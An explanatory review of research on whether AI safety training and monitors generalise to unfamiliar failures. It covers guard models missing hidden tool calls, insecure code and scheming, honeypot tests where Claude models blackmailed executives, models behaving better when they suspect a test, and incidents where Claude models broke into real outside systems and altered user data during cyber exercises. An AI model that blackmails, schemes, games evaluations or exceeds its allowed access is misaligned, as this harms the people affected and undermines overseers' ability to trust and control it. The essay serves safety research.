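The matrix $V$ measures how much the surface affects the representation. Ideally the surface would have no effect, and the representation would be $W_\star z$ for some correct map $W_\star$. In each family $c$ of trick questions, the surface depends on the meaning through $n = A_c z$, so the representation is $(W + VA_c)z$. Getting every family right requires $W + VA_c \approx W_\star$ for every $c$. Averaging this condition over families and subtracting the result gives $V(A_c - \bar A) \approx 0$, where $\bar A$ is the average of the $A_c$. So if different families attach different surfaces to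 the same meaning, the model can get them all right only by ignoring those differences.

The training places no such limit on surface features that never varied. Let $\rho$ be the typical size of the change that a disguise makes to a request's surface, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between that change and the directions that varied in training. The average shift $D$ that the disguise causes in the model's representation satisfies

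$$D \;\leq\; \rho\left[\frac{\cos\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mu}} + L\sin\alpha\right].$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the error on trick questions, $\mu$ is a lower limit on how much meanings vary within each family, and $\kappa$ is the variation in the least varied trained direction. $L$ is the model's sensitivity to surface changes in the untrained directions. Better training lowers $\mathcal{E}$ and so shrinks the first term, but the proposition puts no limit on $L$.

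Suppose $\rho$ and $L$ are both 1 and good training has reduced $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}/\mu}/\kappa$ to 0.1. For a disguise that lies entirely within the trained directions, the limit on the shift is 0.1. At an angle of 30 degrees, three quarters of the squared change is still in those directions, but the limit is 0.59. Further training that halved the first term would lower the limit only to 0.54. At 90 degrees the limit is 1, and training on more questions of the same types would not change it.

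Adding new families can bring more directions into training and so reduce the angle, but if a new direction varies only a little, $\kappa$ falls and the first term grows. The proposition is therefore a precise version of the coverage hypothesis, but for ways of being misleading instead of kinds of harm. The model may still succeed when the limit is large, since its sensitivity in the untrained directions might happen to be low. Wang, Xu and colleagues treat the result as a qualitative explanation and did not measure the angle or the other geometric quantities.

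The models' written reasoning gives another reason to doubt that the training works by helping them see through disguises. Compared with safety training alone, adding practice on trick questions changed how often models identified the underlying request by between −1.9 and +1.1 percentage points, which is consistent with no change. But the share of cases in which the model both identified the request and let a safety rule decide the reply, before any harmful planning, rose by 14 to 16 points. The models already recognized many of the disguised requests, and the practice seems mainly to have made them apply safety rules to them.

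## Do safety monitors trained on more kinds of failure catch a new kind?

Refusal training changes how a chatbot answers. A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and add a monitor, a separate system that reads each conversation and flags anything that looks wrong. Most monitors are guard models, which can check for harmful requests and for misbehaviour by the chatbot, such as lying to a user.

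Released guard models are hard to test on a new kind of failure. Their developers have usually trained them on enormous safety datasets, and a failure that is new this year will probably be in next year's training data. In MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues got around this by training their own guards on a narrow set of conversations and testing them on well-known failures they had left out.

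### Seven failures left out of training

The training set contains 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to chatbots. A language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model labeled each reply by scoring how harmful it was. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained language models to predict these labels and set each resulting guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

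The table shows what a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, flagged at that threshold.

| Failure left out of training | What happens in the conversation | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A user disguises a harmful request and the assistant answers it | 46.3% |
| Missing tools | A tool fails or doesn't exist, and the assistant pretends it worked | 0.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 2.8% |
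| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with a security hole | 0.0% |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid detection | 37.1% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
| Controlling | The assistant steers the user towards self-damaging choices | 82.7% |

The same guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on. It also worked on some new kinds of failure, but it was nearly useless on three of the seven.

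The guard flagged none of the 1,998 insecure code conversations. If it had scored them like ordinary safe chat, it would have flagged 1%, or about 20. A guard that became less certain on unfamiliar inputs should have given at least some of these conversations a higher score. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard did poorly on missing tools because tool calls in its training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe", which taught it that conversations with tool calls are safe.

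The researchers also checked whether the failures were absent from training. They used a language model to search samples of the guard's training data for each failure's defining property. It flagged about 1% of conversations or fewer for most failures, but 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling behaviour. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the language model's errors. Still, the guard did best on controlling behaviour, so some of that 82.7% may come from overlap with the training data. All seven failures may also have appeared in the text used for pretraining, as they would for any real guard.

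### One extra kind or six

Feng and colleagues then asked whether a guard trained on more kinds of failure would do better on a kind it still hadn't seen. They couldn't test this just by adding the other six failures to the training data, because some failures resemble one another. For instance, training on hidden tool calls raised the 9B guard's recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. That gain could come entirely from the similarity between the two failures, not from more varied training.

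They therefore compared two setups. In "union", they trained six guards, each on the basic set plus one of the six other failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any guard flagged it. In "all-but-one", they trained a single guard on the basic set plus all six failures. Both setups can benefit if one of the six closely resembles the held-out failure, but only the all-but-one guard can learn from seeing the failures together. If it does much better than the union, variety itself has probably helped.

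The table gives recall for the 9B guards. The averages are recalculated over the seven held-out failures, because the averages Feng and colleagues published appear to include the familiar unsafe conversations too, which raises the basic guard's figure from 31.3% to 38.8%. The "best single addition" column, also derived from their results, gives the highest recall that any of the six guards achieved on each failure.

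| Held-out failure | Basic training | Best single addition | Union of six guards | One guard, all six additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 59.9% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 20.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 57.5% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
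| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Average (recalculated) | 31.3% | 44.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The all-but-one guard did much better than the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, about the same on most other failures, and worse on jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity can help with some new failures, but that the effect isn't robust and developers shouldn't rely on diversity alone.

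### Is the comparison fair to diversity?

The union has an advantage that the comparison doesn't correct for. Each of its six guards is allowed to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. The combined rate would be 1% if all six made the same mistakes and $1 - 0.99^6$, or about 5.9%, if their false alarms were independent. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since guards trained on mostly the same data tend to agree. Even a modest increase would matter. Letting the basic guard flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1% raised its published average from 38.8% to 44.1%, a gain about as large as the gap between union and all-but-one.

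Comparing the all-but-one guard with the best single addition removes this problem, since both have the same 1% limit. The comparison still slightly favours the single guards, because nobody could know in advance which one to pick. Even so, the all-but-one 9B guard does better on all seven failures, though by less than three points on five of them. It has a small lead on jailbreaks, where it had appeared to do worse.

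The evidence for diversity therefore looks slightly stronger than the researchers' own comparison suggests, at least for this model. The results are less consistent across the six models they trained, again based on recalculated averages over the seven held-out failures.

| Base model | Basic training | Best single addition | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 31.5% | 34.3% | 36.7% |
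| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 44.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 45.7% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 28.8% | 32.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

The all-but-one guard beat the best single addition on average for every base model, by 0.6 to 7.5 points. But the single addition alone produced most of the improvement over basic training. Much of the remaining improvement came from scheming, where the all-but-one guard did better with every base model. Without scheming, its average lead over the best single addition shrinks from 4.1 points to about 1.5.

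Scheming may be a special case because the assistant in these conversations writes out its bad intentions before replying. A guard trained on several kinds of misbehaviour may easily recognize those intentions. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Training on more kinds of failure sometimes made a guard worse at catching a new kind, perhaps because it learned less from the most relevant one. With Qwen2.5 32B, adding only hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 27.6%. Adding the other five available failures as well lowered it to 7.3%. The smallest Gemma guard showed a similar but less severe drop.

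The comparison is also biased in favour of diversity. The seven sets hold between 583 and 2,203 conversations each. If the researchers used them whole, the all-but-one guard trained on at least 8,000 extra unsafe conversations, several times as many as any guard with a single added set, so some of its lead could come from the amount of data. A test could separate the effects of quantity and diversity by keeping the amount of data fixed while varying the number of kinds, as Yao and colleagues did for image outliers.

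On balance, the experiment supports a modest version of the recognition hypothesis for a few failures and the coverage hypothesis for most of the improvement. Insecure code is the clearest case for coverage. None of the other six failures closely resembled it, and after training on all six, the 9B guard flagged 1.9% of insecure code, barely more than the 1% of familiar safe chat it would flag.

### New attacks with an old purpose

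In several other tests, monitors transferred much better to attacks left out of training. *AgentRedBench* (2026) covers AI agents that work in business software such as Slack, where an attacker can hide instructions in the content an agent reads. Its guard, trained on two of three attack types, caught 82% to 89% of the third. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out one of four attack families at a time, and its detector caught an average of 99.98% of the missing family with no false alarms.

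In the second case, all four attack families are attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions, so a detector can learn what such a request looks like from any three and recognize it in the fourth. *AgentRedBench* attributes its own result to "generalisable surface markers". These attacks used new methods but had the same purpose as the ones in training, whereas insecure code in MOOD differs from harmful chat in almost every respect.

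Variety may not be needed when transfer is this easy. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts parts of the chatbot itself instead of monitoring it. The defence rejected 96.6% of attacks when trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and computer-optimized ones, and 96.4% when trained on plain harmful requests alone. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied changes to the text around an attack rather than to its method. Their monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 87.9% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, often near a million tokens. It also raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts, so it treated nearly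 all long prompts as safe, much as the MOOD guard treated tool calls.

Adding long prompts to the training data cut the miss rate to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. A redesigned probe, which scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score, missed only 3.0% even though its training data included no long prompts. For this kind of change, a better design made up for most of the missing variety. Both probes missed far more attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The probe trained with long prompts missed 35.5% of these, compared with 43.4% for the same design trained without them and 42.5% for the redesigned probe. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization takes both good design and diverse training data.

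### More datasets, more shortcuts

Counting datasets, as developers often do, can be a misleading way to measure the breadth of safety training. Fomin (2026) shows why in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He assembled 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts (105,000 in total) and trained probes on the activations of several language models. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but only 0.912 when he left one collection out of training at a time and tested on it. For the smallest model he tested, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

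Six of the collections were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A probe can do well on those by recognizing the collection, for example by the layout of an email, without learning anything about harm. Fomin found that a simple classifier could name a prompt's collection with up to 96.6% accuracy. Each new dataset therefore adds its own shortcuts. He tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data or removing the features that identify a collection, and none came close to eliminating the gap.

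Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. For plain harmful requests, accuracy was 71.1% when the probe trained on one of the category's two collections and was tested on the other, but it fell to 44.6% when the probe trained on neither. Training on a similar collection again helped a great deal. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in outside content, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point. The jailbreak result is weaker evidence that the probe can catch a new kind of attack, because several mixed collections also contain jailbreaks and presumably stayed in training.

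Less variety helped in one case, where the probe's accuracy on malicious emails rose by 9.9 points after Fomin removed two other collections of hidden instructions from its training data. As with missing tools in MOOD, examples from a related category seem to have taught the probe something that didn't apply to these emails.

### Guards already in use

Released guard models have far broader training than any in these experiments, but they can still be much less accurate on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

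Young suspects the guards had trained on some of the public prompts but says he can't prove it. The new prompts were also a harder type. Many put a harmful request in a respectable business or research setting. In one, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. A guard that allows this request isn't obviously wrong, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

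He singles out IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small drop in accuracy, from 56.2% to 49.7%. But the model was right only about half the time on both sets, so its accuracy had little room to fall. In a stricter test, *Poly-Guard* (2025) took harmful examples that five guards had all flagged and modified them to evade detection. More than 90% of the modified examples got past a Granite Guardian model of the same size, while 19.8% got past WildGuard.

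Another option is to ask a strong general model, without specialized training, whether a conversation is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general models with a very simple prompt consistently beat five commercial monitoring systems. But *BELLS-O* (2026) found that specialized classifiers did just as well, and faster, when the harms fitted a stable list of categories. On disguised requests, only general models combined high detection with a tolerable rate of false alarms. The exception was prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a model's input), where two dedicated detectors did best.

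This is some evidence that breadth in pretraining helps more with new disguises than breadth in safety data. But the general models are also more capable and also had safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Developers of specialized monitors don't seem to count on a monitor trained on one kind of harm to catch another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) predicts that extending its probes to biological weapons will require new training data and evaluations.

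### Asking whether a conversation is unfamiliar

If a guard doesn't classify a new kind of failure as harmful, another detector might still flag it as new. Feng and colleagues tried this by adding out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors to their guards.

One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict safe conversations, so unusual ones should score high. Sycophantic replies do score high because they are full of extravagant praise. But the score is averaged over the whole conversation, and a false claim that a tool worked may take up one ordinary-looking sentence in a long exchange, which barely raises the average.

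The other detector uses Mahalanobis distance, as Li and colleagues did with images. Let $h(x)$ be the guard's internal features at the end of conversation $x$, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of those features over safe training conversations. The distance is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}.$$

The covariance captures how the features vary together. If two features nearly always rise together in safe conversations, a conversation where one is high and the other is low counts as distant, even if each value is common on its own.

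The researchers added each detector's score to the guard's:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so no held-out failure influenced the choice. They also tried taking the highest score from an ensemble of five guards, and asking a model to rate its own certainty in words.

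They translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to measure the downside. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, with recall again recalculated over the seven held-out failures.

| Monitor | Held-out failures flagged | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five guards | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
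| Guard + Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both detectors | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The ensemble failed because its members gave highly correlated scores. All five guards had learned to score tool calls wrongly in the same way, so the highest score was no more useful than any other.

The detectors helped most with jailbreaks, where using both raised recall from 46.3% to 70.0%. They helped little with insecure code or either kind of tool deception, and no method reached 20% recall on any of those three. When the researchers plotted the features of their largest Qwen guard, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, as did some of the new failures. As with Li and colleagues' image classifiers, training had put little pressure on the guard to represent differences that didn't affect its labels.

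Feng and colleagues point out that their smallest Qwen guard with both detectors matched a guard 20 times its size that had neither. But adding labelled examples of the six other failures raised the 9B guard's average recall by about 20 points, compared with 8 for the best detector. They did not report combining the detectors with this broader training.

### Harmless novelty

With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged harmless Swahili more often than it flagged any of the seven failures. It had detected an unfamiliar language, as a novelty detector should, but a developer with Swahili-speaking users could not deploy it. The 1% limit on false alarms did not reveal this problem because it applies only to familiar conversations.

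After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, false alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6% and average recall on the failures stayed the same. But someone has to notice each new kind of harmless conversation and add examples of it by hand. As with the robot detector VLA-FAIL, widening what counts as normal could also make the detector miss real failures, in this case harmful conversations in Swahili.

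*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result for a system trained only on about 40,000 safe English prompts. The system uses three text models to turn each new prompt into numbers, compares it with the most similar safe prompts, and flags it if its position among them is unusual. On one collection of offensive posts, it caught 95% of the harmful examples while flagging 2.0% of safe prompts. At the same catch rate, the best competing method flagged 75.2% of safe prompts. The paper also reports nearly constant performance in more than 14 languages.

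That seems to contradict the Swahili result, but the tests differ. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful examples from each benchmark and the safe ones from their own collection, which also supplied the training prompts. If those safe prompts were in English, a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would score very well. An offensive social media post also differs from a chatbot request in style as well as content, so the detector could be recognizing which collection a text came from, as Fomin's probes did. A better comparison would use harmless prompts in the same languages and styles as the harmful ones.

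Detectors that rely on novelty alone also separate safe from unsafe prompts less well than detectors trained on labelled examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors fitted to safe data from six language models. Its two methods group similar safe prompts and compare a new prompt with the nearest group, using only a small set of relevant features. The better method reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.94, depending on the model, and plain Mahalanobis distance often scored nearly as well. A simple probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Because the probe was trained on examples of the harms, its score measures how much labels help, not how well it would detect a new harm.

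One way to handle false alarms is to send unfamiliar conversations to people instead of blocking them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in commercial use that compares each conversation with its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and sets aside any that are more isolated than 99% of the training conversations. Staff then decide whether a cluster of these conversations is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. If it is a new harm, a language model writes more examples of it, and the developers retrain the guard and recalculate the novelty threshold so that the category no longer counts as new.

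## Do varied safety environments make AI agents careful in unfamiliar situations?

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request has to judge only one message. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email or a command line, and it may come across a danger that nobody mentioned, like the robots that met a hazard halfway through a chore. Developers can't list every such situation in advance, so they depend on safety training that carries over to new ones.

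Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In one test, an agent reads a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut the agent down, and that he is having an affair, which the agent could use to blackmail him. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave, and the Claude 4 models sometimes did.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to the models' safety training, most of which was ordinary chat without tool use. Alt suggested a similar explanation for why language models were careful in chat but not when controlling a robot. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations the safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more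 often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude.

### Training close to the test

The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. In each one, the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the bait, then measured its average rate of harmful actions in three honeypot tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table compares this with their later attempts. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

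| Training data added | Size | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios in which it declines and discusses its values | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on examples of declining in nearly identical scenarios helped surprisingly little. To get replies that discussed values, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the transcripts, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training on the transcripts.

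The advice data looked quite different from the tests. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The user has the dilemma, and the model only has to give good advice. Even so, this training matched the largest set of test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the data. (The post's introduction says that it reduced the rate to zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.)

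The two kinds of training differed more on a held-out assessment, in which another AI model acts out many kinds of scenario and scores the responses. Test-like training had almost eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypots but did not reduce it on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very unlike those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

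The coverage hypothesis predicts the narrow gain from test-like training. The advice result looks better for the recognition hypothesis, because the model was trained on advising people in chat and then resisted temptation as an agent. But to generate the advice data, the researchers described the behaviour that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest, and asked a model for principles that applied to it. The training therefore covered the principle behind the test but not the setting, which makes the test closer to covariate shift than to a novel danger.

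### The same requests in new surroundings

Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly with reinforcement learning. They took the base model behind Sonnet 4, after some supervised training, and trained it on several mixtures of safety environments. The original environments covered many topics. Most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak from a user, with at most a brief system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model).

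For the more varied version, the researchers left the user's message unchanged but added tool descriptions and made the system prompts more varied and complex. Some system prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools were never useful for the task, and every conversation included a human user, so the new environments still did not look much like the honeypots.

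The model's honeypot scores improved noticeably faster when training included these environments. The post shows this in training curves and gives no percentages in its text. Its introduction says that the change "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but the section reporting the experiment calls the gain "small but significant". The smaller claim seems safer, especially since the post emphasizes faster improvement, which doesn't always lead to a better final score.

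The users' requests were the same, so new kinds of harm can't explain the gain. Variety in the tools or system prompts must have helped, but the researchers changed both together, so we don't know which mattered more. Coverage is still a plausible explanation, because the honeypots involve tools, and a model trained on harmful requests only in plain chat might have learned to be careful only there. The MOOD guard's blind spot for tool calls seemed to have a similar cause.

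### From health advice to honest coding

In June 2026, OpenAI published a broader test of transfer, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They generated conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering, that called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. In one conversation, a director wants the lights on 620 working robots to look brighter for a tour in 50 minutes. A good reply avoids updating the whole fleet just to make it look better.

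Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply, which determined the reward. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

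They then repeated the experiment using only health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

This is some of the strongest evidence for the recognition hypothesis, because medical conversations and coding tasks have little in common on the surface. But both may involve honesty, since admitting that a medical study can't be verified and admitting that a program doesn't work both avoid deceiving someone. Jagadeesh and colleagues include such shared tendencies in their central hypothesis. If they are right, the model can respond well in a new setting when the right response is one it has already learned, such as telling the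 truth. That wouldn't necessarily help it notice a hazard that depends on unfamiliar facts, such as pressure in a sealed jar.

The health result also complicates the case for variety, because a single domain produced broad improvement. The two average gains come from different sets of evaluations, so they don't show whether twelve domains worked better than one. The researchers did not report increasing the number of domains gradually.

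Some of the improvement could have come from the model refusing more often, since its refusal rate on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also improved on tests of science and software engineering, which the new rewards did not target, so part of its better behaviour may come from being more capable rather than more careful.

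### More situations or better reasons?

These results seem to have different causes. The experiment with tools varied the situations, while the advice data included fuller reasons for good behaviour. A few comparisons kept the situations roughly the same and changed what the model learned to do in them.

Kutasov and colleagues tried leaving out steps when producing the advice data. In the last step, a model rewrites each reply to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, close to the 22% before any training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations as before but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the fifteen traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten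 evaluations, while the original rewards had produced significant gains on seven.

So varied situations did little by themselves, and the quality of the replies or rewards mattered a great deal. But neither comparison isolates the effect of explaining the reasons. Rewriting a reply can change the advice as well as the reasons for it. OpenAI's model learned from rewards for its own good replies rather than by copying written explanations, so broad transfer doesn't seem to require example answers that spell out the reasons.

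Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separated the effect of reasons from the effect of examples more cleanly. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on invented documents about a specification, or spec, which describes how the model should behave and why. In a toy experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B read documents that explained the same taste in cheese differently, one set as a preference for affordable things and the other as a preference for American ones. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese, so only the reasons differed. The copy given the affordability reason later preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

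They then tested the method on a company email agent that learns it may be replaced. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. For Qwen3-32B, this advantage disappeared when the researchers used far more examples, because both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The spec also gave direct guidance about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, so the test again involved a familiar principle in a new setting.

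Their last experiment comes closest to comparing breadth with depth. They wrote a spec with five rules, then made two longer versions of equal length, one explaining the values behind each rule and the other adding many detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, explanations cut policy misuse from 20% to 2%, while subrules cut it to 12%. For Qwen3-32B, explanations cut it from 6% to 0%, and subrules cut it to 2%.

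Adding subrules is different from adding situations, so the experiment can't settle the question for training environments. Reasons and coverage probably both help, and reasons are probably better at keeping a model from reasoning its way around a rule. Kutasov and colleagues likewise report that the gains from documents, advice and varied environments add to one another.

### Learning to recognize tests

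A model might also do better on these evaluations because it realizes that they are tests. Much of the new safety training consists of invented dilemmas, which tend to have a lot in common. For example, evidence of an affair turns up just when the agent needs it, and nobody seems to be watching. A model could do well in training by being careful in general, or only when a situation looks contrived. Both rules would give excellent results on artificial tests, but the second wouldn't help with real danger that looks ordinary.

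Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, reports that the model refused or objected in about 13% of transcripts from automated alignment tests because it suspected a test. Anthropic could not fully explain this, but expected that it was related to the model's harmlessness training, which the company had expanded to cover behaviours similar to some of those in the tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1.

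The model's internal features changed in a similar way. Anthropic compared an early version with the final one on honeypots much like those used in training, and the feature whose activity rose most was associated with fake or suspicious content. The measurement covered only the prompts, so it did not depend on the model's replies. But when the institute asked the model directly to tell tests from real use, it was no better than earlier models. Training seems to have made the model more likely to think about tests without making it better at identifying them.

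This affects how much the test results mean. Pan argues on the Alignment Forum that awareness of being evaluated seems to make Sonnet 4.5 look meaningfully better behaved. The same concern applies to other models. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, one kind of safety training reduced scheming about thirtyfold in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but the models became more aware of their situation during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, another FAR.AI talk, says that removing awareness of evaluation increases covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduces it.

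Anthropic tested how much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement depended on the model recognizing tests. When researchers suppressed internal features related to this recognition, in effect making the situation seem more real to the model, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. But even in the worst case, the model behaved no worse than Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, and in most cases it behaved better. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explains only part of the improvement. It also found no significant difference between the model's behaviour in evaluations and in early everyday use, though agents rarely have an opportunity for blackmail in everyday use.

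Jagadeesh and colleagues also reply that 16 of their 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. That makes it unlikely that the gains came only from the model recognizing artificial prompts. But the average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model recognizing tests could explain some of that gap, but so could differences in what the evaluations measured or how much room for improvement they left.

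One possible remedy is to vary the form of the safety scenarios much more, so that they no longer share an obvious style and should be harder to recognize as tests. But a rare, high-stakes situation will look unusual whether it is real or a test, however well the test is written. If models learn that unusual situations are usually tests, they will probably sometimes mistake real danger for a test.

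### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

That mistake happened in 2026, but it did not make the model more careful. In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a secret piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

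The four models had received broad safety training, but its form varied. Anthropic says it has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for every production model since Opus 4.5, which would include two of the four.

| Model | What it did | How it described the systems it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
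| Internal research model | Broke into a neighbouring system after its assigned target shut down | Simulated, until it recognized a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional one, then downloaded and altered user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine after trying and failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

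In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models seemed to have attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulations. Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in its September assessment, because some of the models had enough evidence to tell that the systems were real.

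Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps. The model could recognize the evidence when it saw each result alone, but it interpreted the evidence differently during the task.

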